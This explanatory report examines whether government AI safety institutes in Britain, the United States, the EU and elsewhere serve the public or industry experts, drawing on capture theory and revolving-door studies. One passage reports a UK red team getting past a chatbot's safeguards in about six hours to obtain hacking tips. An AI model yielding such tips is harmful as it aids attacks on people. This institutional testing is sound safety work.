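# Do government AI safety institutes represent the public or mainly industry experts?

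## What AI safety institutes are and what representing the public means

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks, usually without the power to compel the companies that make them. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up bodies similar to the British one.

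The founders of AI safety institutes presented them as acting for the public, but a government that wants its own testers has to hire from AI companies or from the universities and non-profits around them. Few people elsewhere have the skills to test a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top AI companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Governments also need the companies' consent to test unreleased models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the relationship with industry as productively close, and reports critics' worry that it might affect the institutes' impartiality. Staff with no such ties might be independent but unable to do the job, so the number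 of former OpenAI employees at an institute does not by itself show whom it serves.

### The UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, known as the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* traces it to a Downing Street meeting that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development surprised even them. So company leaders helped persuade the government that it needed to act, but Sunak's recollection is not evidence about whether they also helped decide what the institute would test.

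The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out these changes. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, led the work to establish it while he was Sunak's adviser on AI, according to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he took over in August 2026 from an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The chair is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer until September and is now vice-chair, as announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung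 appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, while the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announced the hire of one of the institute's strategists, describes it as growing "from dozens to hundreds". The figures probably differ because some leave out the policy, operations and strategy teams.

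DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. A red team does part of this work by attacking systems to find their weaknesses. In spring 2026 it got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got the chatbot to give hacking tips. The testers pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. This work depends on access agreements, which are usually voluntary and let an institute test a company's models, often before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to demand a model and would need legislation to gain that power. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to hold new models back from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed. The New York Times reports that even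 in normal times the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models.

### The US centre

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Araujo and colleagues found that it had around a dozen staff in 2024. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

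The centre has had no permanent head since July 2026, when Chris Fall resigned three months after taking over, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fall's predecessor had lasted days. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, is now also the centre's acting director, but it is less clear who actually runs it. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials in the spring to co-manage the centre, and the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House. Two former officials separately described a similar informal arrangement to the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried. Most of this comes from anonymous sources, but the accounts are consistent.

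Like the British institute, the centre relies on developers' cooperation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national security risks (above all cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons), and assessments of foreign systems. It lists no power to inspect a company or stop a release.

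### The EU AI Office and the other institutes

The EU AI Office does much of what an AI safety institute does, but it also enforces a law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up in early 2024 within its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, and made Lucilla Sioli, a Commission official, its first head. The Commission planned for about 140 staff, and Araujo and colleagues put the set-up funding at €46.5 million. They note that the office has a unit for AI safety, evaluates models and sits in the international network of institutes. Under the AI Act, the Commission, acting through the office, also supervises general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model against the developer's will, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market,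 and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Governments elsewhere have mostly followed the British and American pattern. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues collected the funding figures below for Canada and Singapore.

| Country | Start | Home | Main work | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government agency | Evaluations, guidance and standards | Unclear |
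| Singapore | May 2024, when the government gave the role to an existing centre | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Research and testing methods | $37 million to set up the original centre in 2022 |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal industry department | Research and evaluations | C$50 million |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, which the state funds | Evaluations and research | Unclear |
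| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Research spread across partner universities | Unclear |

Undue industry influence is harder to detect in an institute that only tests and advises than in a regulator. In a regulator, the signs can include lenient licences, inspections that never happen and small fines. A testing institute issues no licences and levies no fines, and the British founding paper ruled out calling any system "safe" and disclaimed responsibility for release decisions. Companies can influence such a body only through its choices about which risks to test for, what to publish, which findings to share only with the developer, and what to tell ministers. These choices leave fewer records than a fine does. The New York Times reports that the British institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies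 and companies. There can be good security reasons for this, since publishing a method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot is dangerous, but it prevents outsiders from checking many of the institute's most important choices.

### What the bodies claim

The UK has made the most explicit claim to act in the public interest. In the founding paper, the government called its institute "the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest". The paper also referred to "publicly accountable evaluations" and evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". Sunak later told The New York Times that companies cannot be left to mark their own homework and that checking it "is the job of democratic institutions".

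The paper also suggested that the institute might build platforms for the public to give collective input into training models and assessing their risks, and might help set up a process for the broader public to report harms. Ministers offered these as possible examples of what the institute could do, so it would be unfair to treat them as promises. They did not claim anywhere in the paper that the institute's staff would resemble the population.

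When Lutnick remade the US institute in 2025, NIST (2025) described the new centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government", a phrase that remains in its current mission statement. An agency can be a point of contact for a group without serving its interests, as a tax office is for taxpayers. Perhaps more telling, the statement names national security and American dominance of international standards among the centre's purposes but does not mention the public. One of the centre's tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Many American developers would welcome that, but it is also the policy of an elected president, and the wording alone cannot show whether the task reflects industry's wishes or the president's policy.

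The EU's AI Act is meant to support a working single market, promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, and provide a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The AI Office therefore has legal duties towards both the public and the market, and anyone who thinks it has neglected either can cite the Act.

### Five senses of representation

Saying that a public body represents people can mean several things. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), a work of political theory, is the standard account of these meanings and of why people who use the word so often misunderstand each other. Pitkin was writing mainly about legislatures, but each meaning can be turned into a question to check against an institute's records.

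Under the **authorisation** view, a representative is anyone who has been given the right to act for others. This makes it important who appoints an institute's head and who writes its remit. In Britain, the government of the day does both. Ministers created the AI Security Institute by announcement, without a founding statute, and could close it the same way. The institute did advertise the director's job publicly in 2026, in *Director AISI*. The EU AI Office has stronger authorisation, because its powers come from an act that the European Parliament and the member states' governments both passed.

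**Accountability** means that representatives must eventually answer for what they did. For an institute, it depends on who can summon the head, see the results and dismiss the people responsible. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the UK institute, and in September it complained to de Zoete that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). That is a poor showing, but the delay ran across parliament's summer recess, the move to the Cabinet Office and a change of director, so it is better evidence of disorder than of evasion.

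Pitkin regarded both of these senses as formal because they cover how representation begins and ends, but not what the representative does in between. An official could be properly appointed and answer every summons, yet still serve someone other than the public.

**Descriptive representation** means that a body resembles the people it represents. John Adams wanted a legislature to be a portrait of the people in miniature, and people apply the same idea when they complain that AI policy is in the hands of a few hundred people with similar degrees. The evidence for it is the backgrounds of staff and advisers, and whether any seat is reserved for a lay member, someone chosen for *not* belonging to the profession or industry concerned. It makes little sense to expect this kind of representation from a red team, any more than from a hospital's surgeons, because the work requires specialist skills.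 It makes more sense for advisory boards, whose members don't need to know how to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The AI Security Institute describes its board as made up of "national security and machine learning leaders".

In **symbolic representation**, something stands for a group because people accept that it does, as a flag or a monarch stands for a country. A safety institute might stand for the public's concern about AI in the same way. Surveys of trust are the most obvious evidence of this, but they are weak evidence because good publicity can win acceptance for a body that does nothing for the people who trust it, a danger Pitkin emphasized.

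The remaining kind is **substantive representation**, which Pitkin thought central. It means acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them. Representatives may use their own judgement, and may go against what people want when they have good reason to think it would harm them, but they may not do so persistently without an explanation that refers to those people's interests. Judging an institute by this standard means comparing its choices with what the public is known to want, looking for a published reason where they differ, and checking whether outsiders have a way to change its decisions. NIST, for instance, is taking public comments until February 2027 on the US centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra capability a person gains from using an AI system. A comment period is weak evidence of responsiveness until it is known who replied and what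 changed as a result.

Pitkin also set a limit on representation that applies to bodies of specialists. An expert who looks after a helpless child is not representing the child, because there is no one there to respond to. The more a question has a right answer that only experts can find, the less room there is for representation. Some of the institutes' work is of this kind. Whether a chatbot will produce a recipe for anthrax under pressure is a matter of fact, and laypeople would add nothing to the test. But technical skill can only inform, not settle, the choice between spending the budget on anthrax and spending it on chatbots that manipulate lonely people, or the decision about how much risk to accept in return for a useful product. Whose views carry weight matters far more in these judgements than in laboratory tests.

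### Representation through ministers

Civil servants criticised for not looking like the public can reply that they were never supposed to. In a parliamentary system, voters elect members of parliament, ministers answer to parliament, and officials answer to ministers. DSIT (2026) set out this chain eight days before the government announced the department's break-up. Ministers account to Parliament for the department's policies, decisions and actions, and the permanent secretary, its most senior official, is personally accountable for its money. Some public bodies, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, operate at arm's length from the department, with their own boards and accounting officers. The institute is not on the department's list of these bodies. It was a team inside the core department, so it was closer to ministers and had less protection from them.

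An elected politician is still at the top of the chain. Penketh reports in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that Kanishka Narayan, the minister of state for AI, now attends cabinet. On this view, the institute can claim to serve the public without lay staff, just as the Treasury can without lay economists.

This reply shows that an institute can't be judged unrepresentative just because it employs no ordinary citizens, but it doesn't show that political control gives the public any influence over the institute. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. A minister who relies on the institute to identify risks will find it hard to notice if it has been studying the wrong ones. Political control therefore works best where ministers, or the parliamentarians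 who question them, have another source of expertise.

More political control is not always better for the public. The American changes bring the centre closer to the president, the one official whom the whole country votes on, which might count as a gain in formal authorisation and accountability. But critics cited by ABC News fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. In the EU, the chain of accountability from voters is longer because they do not elect the Commission directly, although the European Parliament approves it and can force it to resign.

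### Who counts as an industry expert

People who complain that industry experts run the institutes tend to lump together groups with quite different interests. Four need separating.

- **Current employees** of AI companies have an employer with a direct stake in the outcome. They include people on secondment, a temporary placement during which the company remains their employer and often pays them.
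- **Former employees** no longer take instructions from a company, but they may keep friends there, habits of thought, sometimes shares, and the option of going back. That option is worth a good deal: The New York Times reports a ceiling of £145,000 for the British institute's staff below senior level, against multimillion-dollar packages at the companies.
- **Company-funded academics** hold university posts and depend on firms for grants, computing power or access to models. Their dependence can be slight or nearly total, so the size of the funding matters as much as its existence.
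- **Staff of philanthropically funded safety organisations** work for non-profits that study the dangers of advanced AI, many of them reliant on a small number of donors. They often want stricter rules than the companies do. If they dominate an institute, the public may have a legitimate complaint about a closed circle, but it is not a complaint about industry.

One person can belong to several of these groups, either at once or over a career. A researcher who left OpenAI for a non-profit and then joined a government belongs under both former employees and safety organisations, and counting that person only once would hide one of the ties. Many people at the institutes fit none of the four groups. Beaumont came from an intelligence agency, and Nate Burnikell, the UK institute's chief strategy officer, had spent a decade in government departments. Such people may be loyal to the security services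 or the government of the day, which also differs from loyalty to the public.

People in any of these categories can also own part of an AI company without having worked for it. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic but not an employee, so a register that listed only past employers would have missed his stake. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold it after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation looked likely to reach $900 billion.

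## How a public body can come to serve an industry or a circle of experts

A financial stake like the one Hogarth sold is the most obvious way for a company's interests to influence a public body. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have described several others, some of which require neither money nor dishonesty. They were mostly writing about regulators of banks, railways or polluters, so their theories need some adapting to fit institutes that only test and advise.

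### Industries that want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was disputing the common assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The state can take people's money and forbid them to do things, which no company can do on its own, so industries try to get the state to use those powers for them. They may seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) or official price-fixing.

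An industry may prefer other kinds of government help to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler estimated that US quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

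Stigler's main example was the weight limit on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one. Across 48 states, Stigler found tighter limits where farmers had fewer trucks, where railway journeys were shorter (trucks competed best over short distances) and where the roads were worse. The last finding reflects the public's interest in protecting its roads, so even in Stigler's data the industries were not the only influence.

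Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses very little. Engstrom (2013) describes the stakes as unequal. A quota that costs each household a few dollars can bring a company millions, so only the company will find it worth hiring a lobbyist.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though it became the standard reference for the idea. The article also claims too much, which an anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online publication from Stigler's own university, puts first among the article's five main weaknesses. For AI, the closest equivalent to Stigler's cases would be a costly licence to train frontier models, which the largest developers could afford but newcomers could not.

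Later definitions cover more than the pursuit of favourable rules. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviewed a literature that by then included revolving doors, lobbying through information, and coercion. According to Borges in *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó defines capture as any process by which firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them, and regulation in the broad sense includes every form of state intervention in the economy. This definition is broad enough to cover a body that only publishes test results. But Borges's version of it leaves out the public interest, so it might also treat a company talking an institute out of a badly designed test as capture.

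Borges describes two further pressures that could affect an honest agency. First, companies complain loudly when a regulator's mistake hurts them, but usually nobody notices when a mistake hurts consumers. An AI safety institute that wrongly reported a dangerous flaw in a chatbot would presumably hear from the developer the same day, but it could miss a real flaw for years without anyone objecting. Second, legislators and the public watch a new agency closely and then lose interest, while the industry keeps watching. If AI safety institutes follow that pattern, they will face the greatest risk of industry influence later, since they are about three years old at most.

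### Influence through information and company

Companies can also gain control of an agency through the volume of information they submit. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this information capture and illustrates it with American environmental rules. The law requires the agency to consider every comment it receives. Companies with lawyers and technical staff submit large amounts of detail, and groups with less money drop out because they can't afford to keep reading it all. Officials then hear mainly from one side. Wagner emphasizes that this can happen without anyone intending it, and even when officials are determined to resist.

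An institute that tests models is more likely to have too little information than too much. A developer that offers four days with a new model instead of four weeks in effect decides which tests the institute can run.

In the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators repeatedly gave banks what they wanted. James Kwak, a law professor, doubted that self-interest fully explained this. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he described a less tangible influence, cultural capture, which works in three ways. Officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as belonging to their own group (identity). They defer to people whose social, economic or intellectual standing they consider higher than their own (status), and they are swayed by people in their social networks (relationships). An official might feel all three when meeting a bank's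 lawyer who went to the same law school, earns several times as much, and has children in the same class as the official's.

Kwak supports this with laboratory experiments. In one, researchers labeled some participants "stars" more or less at random, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and said they worked for the bank's existing regulator.

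The same thing could happen at an AI safety institute, where a tester may be examining a model that former colleagues built at a company the whole field admires, but it would be hard to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have more possible causes than are needed to explain them, and that data on officials' social lives are hard to find. Strangers dividing a few dollars in a laboratory are also in a very different situation from officials deciding what to test. Records of where an institute's staff used to work can therefore show that cultural capture could have occurred, but not that it did.

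### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture far too readily. They compare the usual evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before someone murders the father. The police would want to talk to the son, but nobody should convict him on that basis. A claim of capture, in their view, ought to show:

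1. a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that a company had a motive or gained from a decision isn't enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss admit that such a high standard may lead researchers to miss real cases, but they think false alarms are much more common. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest to meeting it. The board controlled entry to the American airline market and, according to Stigler, had not let in any new trunk airlines since 1938. Even in that case, they find the proof of industry action incomplete.

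Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the policy or replacing both it and its agency. They use the term "corrosive capture" when companies get rules weakened, rather than getting the entry barriers that worried Stigler.

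The hardest part is saying what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking to the statutes that elected politicians have passed. That works reasonably well for the EU AI Office, which has the AI Act. The British institute has no founding statute, so a critic would have to rely on its founding paper or on evidence of what the public wants.

### An invented case

Suppose a national institute announces that it will test whether companion chatbots make lonely users dependent on them. Eight months later it drops the project and moves the team to cyberattacks. A company called Corvid owns the most popular companion chatbot and gives the institute early access to its models. Two of the institute's managers used to work at Corvid, and a newspaper calls this capture.

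To justify the charge, the newspaper first needs to explain what the public interest is. It could point out that the institute's remit includes harm to users, and that a parliamentary committee had asked for these tests. But someone could reply that people would prefer the money to go towards preventing cyberattacks if they knew what one could do to a hospital.

The newspaper would then have to examine the shift in policy by comparing the institute's plans before and after, and find out why the institute dropped the project. If the pilot tests gave a different result every time, it may have been sensible to stop spending public money on them. If they worked well and the institute gave no reason for stopping, the charge looks stronger.

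So far, though, the evidence against Corvid consists of a motive and two former employees. Suppose the newspaper obtains emails in which Corvid offers earlier access to its next model if the institute abandons the tests, and the institute's director agrees a week later. Now there is evidence that Corvid acted deliberately, and the timing suggests that it worked. But if the minister had ordered the institute to focus on cyberattacks instead a month earlier, Corvid's offer may have changed nothing. Even if Corvid did cause the decision, one abandoned project would probably amount to weak capture if the institute's other tests still protected people.

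Now suppose there were no emails, and the two managers dropped the project because they, like everyone else at Corvid, had never taken the subject seriously. Under Kwak's theory, this would be cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture unless Corvid had deliberately set out to shape its employees' or the institute's views for its own benefit. Their caution makes sense when someone is accusing a company of wrongdoing. It is less helpful for judging whether an institute represents the public, because the public loses the same tests either way.

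### What experts on AI policy reported

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied capture theory to AI. They count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry brought it about by influencing policymakers through a particular mechanism. This excludes bad policy that governments arrive at by themselves and lobbying that leads to good policy. The researchers listed 15 mechanisms in five groups.

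| Group | Mechanisms | An example from Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction | A company repeatedly stalls a standards committee |
| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; revolving door | A company hires a legislator's chief of staff |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | A company presents its product's benefits and leaves out the risks |
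| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; status | A regulator regularly plays golf with trade association executives |
| Indirect capture | Academic capture; private regulator capture; public relations; media capture | A company funds an academic's research |

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and other civil society organisations, and asked which mechanisms mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in nine. Status had seven mentions, as did influence over the media.

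Agenda-setting means steering attention towards some problems and away from others, or getting officials to adopt a company's measures of success. An institute that only tests and advises is especially vulnerable to agenda-setting because much of its job is choosing what to measure.

Unlike Stigler, most of the interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. One economist thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run might cost a billion dollars. None of the interviewees suggested that companies were then seeking capture through the way governments set up or fund their agencies.

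The experts gave these views of US policy before 2025, when the institute was only a few months old and had not yet become CAISI. Most of them did not think American AI policy was already captured. The researchers chose them partly through personal referrals, contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and showed the experts a list of mechanisms before asking which were important. The list could easily have prompted them to mention mechanisms they would not have thought of themselves. The counts are useful for deciding where to look for influence, but they do not measure how much there was.

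### How a circle of experts narrows advice

A group of experts can also dominate a public body simply because officials find them persuasive. The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of such groups, called epistemic communities, in 1992. He defined them as networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Governments turn to these networks when they face a technical problem they don't understand. Haas did not regard this as an abuse. In earlier work on Mediterranean pollution, he had credited a network of scientists with helping to bring hostile governments into a joint clean-up.

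Such a network can narrow the advice an institute receives even when everyone acts in good faith. A new institute needs staff quickly, so it asks its first recruits whom they would hire, and they recommend people whose work they know. Those people have often worked for the same companies or taken grants from the same foundations, and they tend to have read the same papers. When the institute wants an outside opinion, it approaches the best-known specialists, who trained half of its staff. Each of these choices is reasonable. But when a dozen advisers then agree, a minister may treat their agreement as a dozen independent confirmations, although it may partly reflect their shared background.

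Some simple statistics can illustrate the problem. Suppose n advisers each estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon. They are all equally accurate, and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same mistake. Averaging their estimates helps because unrelated errors tend to cancel out, but shared errors remain. If one adviser's error has variance σ², the average of all n has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The group is therefore worth only as much as this number of fully independent advisers:

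n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twelve equally accurate advisers whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 12/6.5, or about 1.8, independent advisers. A thirteenth adviser from the same circle raises that number by roughly 0.01, and adding more could never raise it above 2. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to about 2.8, as long as the chair gives the outsider's estimate proper weight instead of counting it as one vote among thirteen.

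The figure of 0.5 is illustrative and does not come from any institute's records. The result also depends on the assumption of equal accuracy, and a randomly chosen citizen would probably estimate the risk of a biological weapon much less accurately than the specialists. The argument therefore supports adding a microbiologist from outside the AI world to a technical panel, rather than a lay member. The case for lay members rests on choices such as how much risk to accept, which have no correct value to estimate, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

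### The case for staying close to industry

Close ties between regulators and companies have long aroused suspicion in the United States. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, recalls that associates of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader portrayed the Food and Drug Administration as the industry's puppet. Reiss defends such ties, arguing that companies usually have information no one else has. Wei and colleagues likewise consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly in AI, where governments need companies' technical knowledge.

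An institute that kept out everyone with industry experience would still have to rely on what companies told it, and would struggle to notice when they left something out. A former OpenAI engineer may know which questions OpenAI would rather not answer. Such hires can make an institute less dependent on companies but also more sympathetic to them.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also observes that agencies short of expertise turn to industry experts for guidance, but sees this as one reason to rely on general laws, such as the law of negligence, rather than special laws for AI. Carpenter and Moss are wary of treating the danger of capture as a reason to do without regulation, because a weakly captured agency may still do more good than harm. Dickinson's proposal would also still require testers, because a court hearing a negligence claim against an AI developer would need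 somebody to explain what the model could do.

Another reason to worry less about AI safety institutes than about ordinary regulators is that most institutes lack the state's power to coerce, on which Stigler's theory depends. Companies can't use them to keep out competitors, at least not directly. An industry would gain considerably more from capturing the EU AI Office, which has legal powers.

A body with little power may still be useful to an industry. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while supervising them in little more than name, and predicted that it would increasingly adopt the railways' views over time. Carpenter and Moss, who quote the letter, point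 out that it proves only what one interested observer expected. But AI companies could have the same incentive to keep a weak body in place, since a developer could respond to proposed binding rules by saying that a government institute already tests its models.

### When the dominant experts want stricter rules

Capture theorists usually have companies in mind, but Carpenter and Moss allow that other groups could also capture regulation, including activists who value safety more than the public does. Kwak mentions that some critics accuse the US Environmental Protection Agency of serving environmental groups. He adds that people who choose to work there probably have strong views about protecting the environment. Many people who choose to work at an AI safety institute probably have similarly strong views about AI safety.

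An institute captured by companies should leave different evidence from one dominated by safety researchers. The first might abandon tests that threatened sales, delay embarrassing results or advise ministers against binding rules. The second might spend heavily on catastrophic risks and recommend limits that companies oppose and most people would find too strict. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the first institutes specialised too narrowly, possibly at the expense of work on fairness and bias, or of innovation and national competitiveness. Dominance by safety researchers would explain that narrowness at least as well as industry influence would, although a government could also have chosen a narrow remit for its own reasons.

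Industry and safety experts sometimes want the same policy. A safety researcher might support licences for frontier models out of fear of a catastrophe, and a large developer might support them because they would keep out smaller rivals. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profited from the bans. An investigator could not tell from the policy alone whose influence had prevailed, and would need records of who proposed it and what each side offered or argued.

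The two problems also need different remedies. Making officials sell their shares and stand aside from decisions about former employers can reduce a company's hold over an institute. These rules would do little about a group of researchers who own no shares, have never worked for an AI company and sincerely agree with one another. An institute with that problem would need advisers from other fields and a way for the public to influence its priorities.

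## Measured effects of industry ties and lay members in other regulators

AI safety institutes are too new and too few for anyone to have measured how industry ties affect their decisions. There is better data on older public bodies. Individual examiners at the US patent office have decided more than a million applications, and researchers can trace those examiners' later careers. American drug committees have recorded thousands of votes by advisers who had to declare payments from drug companies. In Britain, the fertility regulator and the body that assesses new treatments have given people from outside the profession a formal role.

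### Officials who go to work for the other side

Economists make two opposite predictions about an official who hopes for a job in industry. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, the official goes easy on likely employers to win their favour. Under the human-capital hypothesis, the official enforces the rules more strictly, because employers pay for skill and a tough record demonstrates it. Which behaviour improves the official's job prospects depends largely on whether employers want influence inside the agency or someone who understands the rules.

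*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners were more lenient toward firms that later hired them. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors, so they have often judged the work of firms they would like to join. The study linked about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to their future employers than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The average grant rate in the sample was 63%.

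There could be innocent explanations for such a gap. The firms that hire examiners might file better applications, or the examiners who leave might be more generous to everybody. But the patent office allocates applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, and the gap remained when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions across firms and each firm's results across examiners. Three further findings point to job prospects as the cause:

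- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might equally have found work. The difference there was 6.2–11%.
- The favouritism towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private hiring and 7.4 in weak years.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, which is where such people tend to look for jobs. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern.

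The patents that examiners granted to future employers also received 21–27% fewer citations in later patents, a rough sign that the inventions were weaker.

The main weakness is that nobody can observe examiners' motives. An examiner's liking for one firm might affect both their decisions and their later job, although that would not easily explain why the effect rises and falls with the job market. The study also can't show a corrupt bargain, and Tabakovic and Wollmann think tacit understandings or social norms are more likely. The firms are law firms. The cover sheet on the office's letters names the examiner and the law firm, but not the company that made the invention, so the results don't show that examiners favoured companies such as Google or General Electric.

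Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to behave differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms. The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. They ignored whether the SEC won, because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement can follow from either weak or aggressive enforcement.

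On most measures, the lawyers who left for law firms were no tougher or softer than the others. The clearest differences were that lawyers who joined firms specialising in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined one at the 75th percentile of specialisation had 28% higher damages in their cases (where there were any), and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve a charge against the chief executive. The last difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The measure of specialisation also rests on few cases, since the typical firm had defended one in the sample and a firm at the 75th percentile had defended two.

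More able lawyers might both win better results and get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues tried to account for this using the lawyers' education and experience, and point out that the public benefits from tough enforcement whichever explanation is right. A bigger problem is that they could only study cases the SEC had already decided to bring, while an official might favour a future employer much earlier by letting an investigation lapse. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any litigation. There were also some signs of leniency in the study itself. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials,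 or went to firms that already employed many SEC alumni.

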